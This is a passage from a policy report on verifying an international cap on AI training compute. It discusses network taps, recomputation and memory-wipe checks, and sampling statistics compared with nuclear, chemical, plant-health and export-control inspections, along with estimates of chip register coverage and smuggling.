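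These are the most relevant measured error rates, but they apply to models answering prompts, so they cannot be used as the check sensitivity for a rack that took part in a prohibited training run. To hide such a run, the operator would have to describe it as something else or supply a false training record, and researchers would need to test how often inspectors detect either deception.

### What the pilots have published

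Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The firm has not reported how often the system misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

Even if every recorded job is genuine, a server might hold a secret, partly trained model in its memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a check that forces such a model out, and the firm has published measurements for it. The inspectorate sends a random starting number, from which the server calculates enough data to fill its memory. Inspectors then request the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. If the operator keeps 1% of the memory for other uses, 299 requests have a 95% chance of exposing it.

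Amodo tested the method on a small computer and on server hardware. It estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take about 43 minutes without the disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. Amodo scaled up both figures from smaller tests and has corrected an earlier version that left out part of the security requirement.

All the linked machines must be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move the hidden data from one to another. If the 100,000 racks form clusters of 134, a monthly sample of 2,210 racks would reach about 95% of the clusters. Wiping each of these clusters for 24 hours would use about 3% of the world's capacity. If inspectors could ignore the disks, the figure would be about 0.1%, assuming that all the trays can be wiped in parallel.

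Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a separate trial at a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, which also run ordinary workloads. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute controls a red team, a group of experts who try to defeat the system. They plan attacks such as falsifying the power readings, sending data over hidden network routes and opening the hardware. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

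The project is due to last 18 months and has not yet published results. It aims, among other things, to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. Even if it meets that target, an operator who diverted a tenth of each rack's capacity might stay within the error, and 1,340 such racks could complete the 30-day training run if the operator could connect them. Lucid also plans to monitor network traffic, which might reveal the connections. It acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot check undeclared chips.

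Neither pilot has a published measured miss rate or false-alarm rate for a complete rack check, and no such figures appear to exist elsewhere. According to Lucid, Amodo's survey of the field lists adversarial testing of recomputation as not yet started. Any check sensitivity used in a sample-size calculation, including the 80% used earlier, is therefore an assumption.

### When a record does not match

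Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. An operator who cannot supply data that matches a stored hash fails the check outright. If the data matches but repeating the computation gives a different output, the job may not be the one declared, the description of its settings may be wrong, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers disagree, the inspectorate's own machine may be at fault.

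An honest operator might lack the records needed to reproduce a tap's hash of raw traffic, because the hash includes packet headers, which operators do not usually keep. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several alternatives, such as hashing only the contents of each packet. The two sides have to agree on what to hash before the first inspection.

Inspectors cannot tell what caused a mismatch from the mismatch alone, because a stray particle that flips one bit in memory and a deliberately false record both produce the wrong output. Commercial services also depart from their specifications for reasons other than illegal training. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies offering the Kimi K2 model matched its reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

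The agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every such fault as a violation, but if they accept malfunction as an excuse too readily, cheats can use it too. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system beforehand and learn which false alarms are common. He also wants them to agree on steps for disclosing more until they can attribute the problem to error or malice, though he does not specify those steps.

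A natural first step would be to draw more records from the same rack and hours. Suppose that one honest record in 1,000 fails by chance, and that half of the records from a prohibited run fail. If inspectors check ten more records, two or more will fail in about one in 22,000 honest cases, but in 99% of cases involving a prohibited run.

Repeated failure to reproduce a recorded output rules out chance, but the cause could still be a defective chip or a wrongly recorded software version. Inspectors can test the hardware by running the declared job on the suspect rack and on a sound one of the same type. If only the suspect rack reproduces the recorded output, it probably has a defect. If neither does, the operator can correct the job description and try again. An honest operator should eventually find settings that reproduce the output, because the declared computation really took place.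 An operator who has disguised a training run has to find a permitted job that gives the same output, which should be much harder. The inspectorate would need to seal the suspect rack in the meantime, so that the operator cannot scrap it and blame the missing hardware.

Investigations also create a risk for honest operators. Cankaya notes that the inspectorate could use its equipment to cause faults on purpose, and that each fault could leak one bit of secret information. He proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, beyond which the inspectorate comes under suspicion.

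### Sampling compared with continuous monitoring

Cankaya's system combines the two approaches. Its taps record continuously, and its computers check only a sample. The recording accounts for most of the cost. Repeating 2,235 rack-hours a month would take about 0.003% of the capacity of 100,000 racks. Checking a chatbot's answers takes even less capacity, because a chip can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. Repeating every training job would take about as much capacity as the original work.

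Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on the much faster internal links about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the external links and $20–150 million for the internal ones. There is so much internal traffic that inspectors would probably have to record only random samples of it.

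Cheaper taps leave more activity unchecked. A tap on the outside links can make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but it does not directly prevent or reveal the training. Internal taps can capture the exchanges that a large training run depends on, though a tap between racks misses traffic within a rack. That traffic often travels over copper cables, which are harder to split than optical fibre. Cankaya expects copper taps to need the cooperation of chip or switch manufacturers and at least a year before production starts.

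Continuous limits on traffic could remove the need for recomputation. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips and limiting traffic between each group and the rest of the network. The limit would leave enough capacity to answer customers' requests but too little to train a frontier model across several groups. This suits a site that has promised not to do large-scale training. It is less useful where some developers hold licences for large runs, and it does not show what the chips within a group are doing.

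Occasional visits to random racks need the least permanent equipment, but without trustworthy records they show only what is happening on the day of the visit. Continuous monitoring covers the time between visits, as long as the operator has not bypassed or altered the monitors. Cankaya proposes that guards and sensors watch the entrances, perimeter and tap cabling at all times, while inspectors examine a random sample of seals, sensors and optical parts. If each rack has its own tap and an operator must disable 134 taps to hide a run, the earlier sample size of 2,210 also applies to the taps.

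## What existing inspectorates do, and what they conclude from samples

No inspectorate samples AI chips, so the best evidence of what a working body can conclude from samples comes from other fields. Four systems check nuclear material, chemical plants, plant shipments and exported goods:

| System | Population | Unit | Sample | Stated confidence | Conclusion the inspectorate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
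| Nuclear safeguards | Material a state has declared | A cylinder, drum or fuel rod | Random within each stratum | 95% in a planning study | Declared material remains in peaceful use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4,441 "other" chemical plants | A plant | 137 in 2024, chosen at random with weights | None in its annual report | No doubts about compliance at the plants visited |
| Plant health | One uniform lot | A fruit, plant or box | From a formula or table | Usually 95% | Infestation is below a stated level |
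| US export controls | Controlled goods sent abroad | A buyer or shipment | Chosen by risk | None | Applies only to the case checked |

### Nuclear material

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to confirm that states keep their material in peaceful use. It samples mainly within sites it already knows about. In 2024, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

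Nuclear inspectors look for the diversion of a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one nuclear weapon. For low-enriched uranium, the fuel of most power reactors, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, applied this figure to models of fuel factories. If the fuel is 3% uranium-235, an operator has to divert 2,500 kg of uranium to obtain 75 kg of the isotope. The study assumed a detection probability of 95%, a false-alarm probability of 5% and about a year to discover the loss.

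Its smallest factory holds some 5,400 items in eight strata. If the operator empties whole items, the usual formula gives these samples for four of the strata:

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride cylinders | 20 | 1,450 kg | 17 |
| Containers of oxide powder | 990 | 13 kg | 16 |
| Containers of scrap | 1,000 | 10 kg | 12 |
| Fuel rods | 2,016 | 2.9 kg | 7 |

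The eight strata together need only about 66 checks because a significant quantity, 2,500 kg, is 3.7% of the uranium in the factory. The 134 racks of the 30-day training run are 0.134% of the invented register, a share nearly 28 times smaller. Nuclear sampling seems to need few checks partly because a significant quantity is a relatively large share of a single factory's stock.

Inspectors distinguish three sizes of defect. A gross defect is an item from which all or most of the material is missing, and a quick test can reveal it. A partial defect is an item from which the operator has removed a substantial fraction of the material. A bias defect is so small that in any one item it looks like ordinary measurement error, but many of them can add up to a significant quantity.

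Reardon and colleagues found that inspectors could meet the 95% goal for gross defects if there were enough of them to do the tests. Partial defects and biases were harder to detect. Random sampling could detect them if the diversion took place before the operator loaded uranium pellets into fuel rods, though perhaps with a lower probability than the goal. After that point, inspectors would probably need to add surveillance or another measure to detect the diversion.

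A prohibited training run can also be spread across many racks as small defects. The 30-day run on 134 racks uses about 96,500 rack-hours. An operator with 5,000 racks could do the same work in about 19 hours by using all of them, if the run still worked efficiently at that scale. Any rack the inspectors sampled would then be non-compliant, but they would have to recognise 19 illicit hours in a month of otherwise legitimate use.

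The agency also checks each factory's books. It adds up the material that came in, subtracts what left and what remains, and calls any difference "material unaccounted for". Measurement errors alone give this figure a standard deviation of about 600 kg in a factory that processes 200 tonnes a year, and about 1,780 kg in one that processes 600 tonnes. If inspectors set the alarm so that 5% of honest factories trigger it, a loss of 2,500 kg would trigger it more than 99% of the time in the smaller factory but only about 40% of the time in the larger one. An inspectorate that compared a data centre's total power use with its declared work would face the same difficulty, because the measurement error grows with the size of the site but the size of a prohibited run does not.

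The comparison with compute fails in other ways. According to the IAEA manual, the operator normally measures every item, and inspectors compare their own measurement of an item with the operator's. Uranium removed from a drum also stays missing until someone puts it back. A prohibited run removes nothing from a chip, so inspectors have to rely on records of what the chip did.

### Iraq and undeclared material

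Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency's inspectors had been visiting for years. The earlier findings could still be correct, because they covered only declared material. Measuring more of that material would not have revealed the material and buildings that Iraq had left out of its declarations.

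The agency's main legal response was the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and must let inspectors visit more places, often at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces there and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium.

The IAEA now draws two conclusions. It applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of these, it reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. The EU (2026) reports 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation, and calls the Protocol indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared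 material.

The broader conclusion is a judgement about a whole state, based on its declarations, inspections and other information rather than calculated from the number of fuel rods that pass inspection. A compute inspectorate could likewise report what it found at registered sites separately from its view of whether unregistered ones exist, though it would have to acknowledge that it had no view on the latter for some states.

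Exempting small holders can prevent the IAEA from drawing even the narrower conclusion. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol. The original version suspended their duty to submit an initial report on all their material and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible yearly conclusion about states that still use that version. The MIRI draft's exemption for small isolated clusters has a similar weakness.

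Wider powers of access do not always resolve inspectors' questions either. According to a summary by Nonproarchive (2025), the IAEA concluded in a May 2025 report that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that the three places had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It complained that Iran had cleaned up sites and withdrawn permission for experienced inspectors. The IAEA has said it cannot give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps resolve the outstanding issues.

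Nuclear material leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, even after an operator has scrubbed the building. An abandoned data centre might leave oversized power cables and cooling pipes, which would suggest that someone had run many machines there, but inspectors couldn't tell from the dust whether those machines had trained a model.

### Thousands of unlike chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a task closer to that of a compute inspectorate, because it has to check thousands of sites that differ in size, equipment and purpose, and nearly all of them do legitimate work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules and sets specific rules for plants that handle them. A much larger group of plants, the "other chemical production facilities", makes unlisted organic chemicals but may have equipment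 that could produce weapons.

In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 4,617 declarable plants of this kind, of which 4,441 were above the inspection threshold. Its inspectors visited 137, or about 3%. At that rate, they would need 32 years to visit each plant once. They inspected 39% of the facilities for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous, and 18% of those for Schedule 2.

The Convention requires the OPCW to choose the other plants at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each plant. Since 2014, a site with several kinds of plants has counted as already inspected if inspectors have visited it under any of the relevant rules, so it should be selected less often. This saves effort, but an operator who has just been inspected can expect a lower chance of another inspection for a while.

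The Convention also limits how many Schedule 3 and "other" plants the OPCW may inspect in one country each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the plants the country has declared, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 40 plants can have at most five inspections, covering 12.5% of its plants, while one with 1,000 can have at most 20, covering 2%. The cap protects large countries from a heavy burden, but it also makes a violation easier to hide at one of their plants. If compute inspectors worked under the same limit, the United States and China would probably have the lowest inspection rates.

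If every plant had been equally likely to be selected and every visit would have revealed any violation, 137 clean visits would show with 95% confidence that at most about 95 plants, or 2.1% of the total, were in violation. If visits revealed only half of the violations at the plants visited, the bound would be roughly 190. The 137 visits had a 27% chance of including at least one violating plant if there were ten, and a 3% chance if there was only one. Five clean years with no repeat visits would lower the 95-plant bound to about 18, provided a violation from the first year was still visible in the fifth.

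These figures are numbers of plants, not measures of their capacity to make weapons. A compute inspectorate that sampled this way would neglect the biggest sites, so under the stratified plan inspectors visit nearly all of them.

Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", their formal term for unresolved doubts about compliance, in any of the 200 industrial inspections. But 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. At three of the 137 "other" plants, they discovered on arrival that the plant was not open to inspection because of an error in its declaration.

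Based on those three visits, and if the 137 were typical, roughly 2% of the register's entries, or nearly 100 plants, should not be on the inspection list. The 95% range is about 20 to 280. Inspectors can't use the same sample to estimate how many plants were wrongly left off the register, because those plants had no chance of selection.

Inspections also vary in depth. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) explains that inspectors verify the declared activities and confirm that a plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. They took and analysed chemical samples in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. In the rest, the chance of detecting a violation depended on records, interviews and what inspectors could see of the equipment. Looking around a chemical plant is informative because making a nerve agent requires suitable vessels, pipes and safety equipment.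 It is less informative in a data centre, where a hall of servers looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

Operators of the "other" plants also get at least five days' notice. That may be tolerable if cleaning out a production line takes longer or leaves residues, but it would give a data centre operator ample time to stop a run and remove the evidence.

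The 137 inspections of "other" plants took 1,141 inspector-days, or a little over eight each. At that rate, the plan for 290 visits to data centres of different sizes would take about 2,400 inspector-days per round, more than the 2,223 the OPCW spent on all its industrial inspections in 2024. A year of monthly rounds would take 13 times that 2024 total. Visits to small clusters might be much quicker, but examining logs could take longer than examining a chemical plant's paperwork.

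The OPCW saves on travel by combining visits. In 2024, its inspectors made 54 sequential missions, 42 of them within a single country. If a compute inspectorate did the same, every other operator in a country would have reason to expect a visit once a team arrived there, while operators elsewhere could expect none for a few days.

The number of inspections depends on budgets as much as on statistics. The OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. In their budget decision (OPCW, 2025), its member states approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the money for 2027 is provisional. India pressed for the return to 241 in its statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), arguing that this was the established practice before the pandemic. Even if all 41 inspections added to the 2024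 total went to "other" plants, the upper bound after a clean year would fall only from 95 plants to 73, and the chance of visiting a particular plant would rise from 3% to 4%.

Syria showed the limits of this system, as Iraq did for the IAEA's. When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*. A dedicated OPCW team questioned the declaration for a decade, during which Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities with six chemical warfare agents, among other things. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had formally raised were still open, and the OPCW's head had concluded that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete.

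Inspectors' access improved after the government fell in December 2024. In March 2026, the OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. It had visited 20 of them in a year, collected about 6,000 documents there, and received more than 50,000 further pages from the new authorities. Inspectors had suspected for years that the register was incomplete, because the declarations contradicted each other and the evidence, but they learned how incomplete it might be only after the change of government.

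### Plant shipments

ISPM 31, the IPPC's international standard for plant health sampling, is behind several of the earlier sample sizes and is much more explicit about statistics than either weapons inspectorate. Before drawing a sample, a country's inspectors choose the level of infestation they want to detect, the confidence they need, the chance of recognising an infested item, and how many infested items they will tolerate in the sample, which is usually zero for quarantine pests.

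Under the standard, inspectors who find nothing can conclude only that infestation is below the chosen level at the chosen confidence. The European version, by EPPO, states, "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent."

Inspectors choose the level according to what is at stake. EPPO reports that they commonly use 99% confidence for plants that growers will put in the ground, and 80–95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. They usually aim to detect infestation levels below 1% in plants for planting and of 5–10% in fruit and vegetables. In a lot of 10,000 items, inspectors must examine 878 to have 99% confidence of detecting a 0.5% infestation, but only 32 to have 80% confidence of detecting a 5% infestation. A compute inspectorate could likewise apply a stricter standard to sites that can train frontier models than to a university's small cluster, as long as operators could not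 combine the small clusters.

ISPM 31 also states that practical limits sometimes determine the level of detection, because inspectors may decide that more intensive inspection is not feasible. This is reasonable if they report the level of detection as well as the confidence level.

Neither figure appears on the certificates that accompany plant exports. In the standard wording, officials certify that they have inspected or tested the goods and that the goods "are considered to be free" from the importing country's quarantine pests. Inspectors sign this statement knowing only that infestation is probably below a certain level. The word "considered" makes the statement a legal judgement that trade can proceed, and importing countries accept it because they can inspect again at the border. A treaty body could similarly certify that a state is "considered" free of unlicensed training. Governments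 would need to understand that the certificate records a decision to accept the remaining risk.

Every calculation under ISPM 31 applies to a single lot, meaning units of one commodity with similar origin, packing and treatment. Inspectors who treat several commodities as one lot for convenience may be unable to draw statistical conclusions from the sample. The standard recommends stratified sampling wherever infestation may vary within a lot. It also permits inspectors to target suspicious items if their only aim is to find a pest, but if they find none, they cannot draw conclusions about the rest of the lot from that sample.

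Plant inspectors have advantages that compute inspectors would lack. They have the whole shipment in front of them, whereas a sample of registered data centres would miss any unregistered ones. Importing countries may also tolerate a little infestation where a pest is unlikely to become established, and they can treat or destroy an infested lot after finding it. If a single illegal run would be too many, a compute inspectorate could not rely on tolerating a few violations or on dealing with them afterwards.

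### Exported chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, sends officials abroad to check what has become of controlled goods, including AI chips. In the early 2020s, it carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these "end-use checks" a year, with only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. These figures cover every kind of controlled product, and the current ones may differ.

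The bureau mostly chooses cases that look risky, which makes sense for catching smugglers. If it finds that 50 of 100 suspicious buyers diverted their chips, that does not mean half of all buyers did. Even if all 100 are honest, the result sets no upper bound on violations among the thousands of buyers the bureau did not suspect. To get an upper bound, the bureau would have to check some buyers chosen at random. With 5,000 foreign buyers, for instance, 200 random checks that found no violations would give an upper bound of about 73 violators.

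*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a think-tank study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that visits to check AI chips are effective but take too much labour and money for routine use, and recommends them for high-risk exports. It also reports that the bureau has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

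For routine checks, the study suggests cheaper methods. An auditor could direct a live video tour of the site, though an operator might stage it or generate false footage with AI. Trusted servers could also measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, to establish the maximum distance between them. This method works continuously once a chip is running but reveals little while it is in transit or in a warehouse. Officials could save physical visits for cases where these checks find an anomaly. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but the bureau has no system yet to accredit them.

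If the location signals were reliable, the inspectorate could check the location of every connected chip and use sampling for harder questions. That would be a better division of labour than sending inspectors to read serial numbers. But Avellar sets a lower standard, that a method can be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive without preventing it. Meeting that standard is enough to hinder smugglers who need to make a profit, although it is a weak basis for certifying that a determined state has no hidden capacity.

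Export checks also establish less than checks on a training limit would need to. They can reveal that a chip has left its authorised country or that its buyer is a front company. They cover chips the United States has sent abroad, not the large stock at home. The study's method for checking use is to compare the customer's declared purpose with public records of its business. This may expose a restaurant that has bought a thousand chips, but not an AI company that has trained too large a model.

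### Three inspections or seven

None of these bodies can use statistics to work out how much risk its members should accept. Governments faced that choice in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the agreement needed visits to suspicious places, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

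Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous events in a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose among the events at random. Three inspections would have had a 28% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have had a 55% chance. Reaching a 95% chance would have taken 22 inspections. Real inspectors would have visited the most suspicious events first, which would have improved the odds under either proposal. Neither three nor seven corresponds to an obvious scientific standard, and the article describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

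More inspections would also have created more opportunities for espionage. The article predicts the same conflict over AI, because information about how a data centre uses its chips could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis of the same records would help inspectors both catch prohibited runs and infer secrets. How many inspections a government wants will therefore depend partly on the secrets it needs to protect, even if it intends to comply.

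The comparison with compute is imperfect because the 1963 negotiators had seismographs, which recorded disturbances wherever they occurred and would have given inspectors a list of suspicious events independent of the other side's declarations. Satellite images and power data may provide something similar for large data centres, but probably not for a run spread over many small ones. The article also warns that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality, whereas a state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly may see no reason to accept inspections.

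The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site inspections, and both countries continued testing underground. Negotiators of a compute limit could likewise restrict only runs too large to hide and leave smaller ones legal.

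## Data on chips and sites: how much could be sampled at all

Nuclear and chemical inspectors learned from Iraq and Syria how much a declaration can leave out. A register of AI chips could also be incomplete, and its coverage is the share of all existing chips that it lists. No treaty register exists yet, so nobody has measured its coverage, but public data on data centres, chip sales and smuggling give some idea of how many chips it might miss.

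### The combined bound

In *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. A summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the scenario's chip tracking at 98.5%, through audited facilities called "whitesites".

Let c be coverage and U the upper bound on the non-compliant share of the register after a clean sample. In the worst case, every unregistered chip is non-compliant, so the bound for all existing chips is:

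(1 − c) + c × U

If the 7.2 million chips on the invented register are 98.5% of the total, about 110,000 chips are unregistered. If inspectors find no violations in a sample of 2,210 racks, the upper bound U is 0.134%, so the combined bound is 1.5% plus 0.13%, or about 1.6%. Checking all 100,000 racks and finding no violations would lower the combined bound only to 1.5%.

The unregistered chips alone have more than eleven times the threshold capacity of 9,650 chips. They could not carry out a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP only if coverage were above about 99.87%:

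| Coverage | Unregistered chips | 30-day runs they could perform at once | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 million | 746 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 800,000 | 83 | 10.1% |
| 97% | 223,000 | 23 | 3.1% |
| 98.5% | 110,000 | 11 | 1.6% |
| 99.87% | 9,400 | Just under one | 0.26% |

Even 99.87% coverage is not quite enough, because an operator could combine 5,000 hidden chips with 65 registered racks. A sample of 2,210 racks would include at least one of those 65 only 77% of the time. If the inspectorate halves the threshold for both hidden chips and registered racks as a safety margin, it needs coverage above 99.93% and a sample of about 4,370 racks.

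Slow runs raise the required coverage further. Monthly rounds catch a year-long run on registered chips about as well as a short one, but they never reach a hidden cluster. Its owner can take a year and use only about 800 chips, and ruling that out would take coverage of 99.99%. Growth in the world's stock also raises the required coverage, since 9,650 chips are only 0.02% of a stock of 50 million. Raising the limit to 10^26 FLOP lowers the required coverage only to 98.7%, because a 30-day run then needs 96,500 chips. That is still slightly above the figure in *Plan A*.

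The 95% confidence in these bounds accounts only for sampling error. Coverage is also an estimate, and if it has a 5% chance of being too high, confidence in the combined bound could be as low as 90%.

### What outsiders can find

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The percentage comes from comparing the database with Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips sold.

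The other 54% may be missing without being secret, because the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, covers mostly American sites and gives priority to the largest. A register based on mandatory declarations should cover much more. But a government that distrusts those declarations would have to check them against evidence the other side does not control, and the database fairly indicates how much a small team can assemble from such evidence.

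Epoch AI's researchers usually hear of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

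The number of chips at a site can be estimated from its cooling units and fans. The amount of heat these can remove indicates the power of the computing equipment, which gives the number of chips, assuming they are the types the owner was buying at the time. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Permits are also useful on their own. Data centres normally need one for their diesel generators, which pollute the air, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity.

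Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, although it tested its cooling model partly on data it had already used to adjust the model. For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the range is about 71,000 to 140,000. An operator could therefore add 10,000 undeclared chips, enough for the 30-day run, without contradicting the images. Satellite images can confirm that a declared site exists and is roughly the declared size, but counting its chips requires a visit.

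Some sites are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

### How unequal the sites are

The 96 sites in the database have a combined capacity of 15.1 GW for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. They range from under 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW, and the five largest hold about 26% of the total. If the database really covers 46% of world capacity, roughly 18 GW is at sites outside it. That could mean just over 100 sites of the same average size, or about 900 sites of 20 MW each.

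Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws the most power, 1,037 MW, and has the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws less, 946 MW, but has the equivalent of 1.11 million. An inspectorate that grouped sites by power alone would put some of them in the wrong stratum.

The largest sites are also more than ten times the size of the "large" ones in the earlier invented example. Under the same assumptions about efficiency, Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six hours using all its chips. Spread over 30 days, the same run would use less than 1% of the site's capacity. If the site consisted of racks of 72 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to check about 340 racks for a 95% chance of finding such a run, compared with 30 at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could easily visit every giant site because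 there are so few, but they would have a lot of work to do at each one.

Outside the United States, even the operator is often unknown. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) searched public sources for 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data-centre projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 of them. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total value. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% by value.

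These figures come from public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024, many of which give no exact investment or number of chips. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a proxy for computing capacity and warn that some countries deliberately underreport, so Chinese projects in particular are probably undercounted. The study is better evidence about who might cooperate with a register than about how many chips the register would contain. A government can often claim legal authority over its companies' activities abroad, so the United States might be able to require American operators to report nearly half of this capacity by value, wherever it is.

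Tenants can be just as hard to identify. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of a site it calls "OpenAI Stargate Abilene", but says that how a site is divided among its users is often secret. A register would therefore have to name tenants as well as owners.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how well current records track chips that someone wants to hide. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

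CNAS modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the second, a cloud company set up as a front buys large batches directly and sends some of them on. CNAS assigned a range to each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, drew values from these ranges many times by computer, and based its estimate on the spread of the results. As a rough comparison, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

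The newest estimate appears to be in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and would be enough for 68 of the 30-day runs at once.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Allowing for undetected smuggling, false allegations and chips that never reached China gives a median estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, and gives a median of 700,000.

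The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%. The combined interval also looks too narrow, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which it acknowledges narrows the result. If one method is sound and the other is badly wrong, averaging does not cancel the error. Choosing at random between the two estimates would instead give a lower limit of 180,000–230,000 and an upper limit of 1.6–2.3 million.

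Smuggled chips could still be listed on a treaty register. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, and a Chinese government that joined a treaty could declare them, especially if the United States agreed not to punish the buyers. If all the smuggled chips stayed hidden but every other chip was declared, coverage would be about 97%.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

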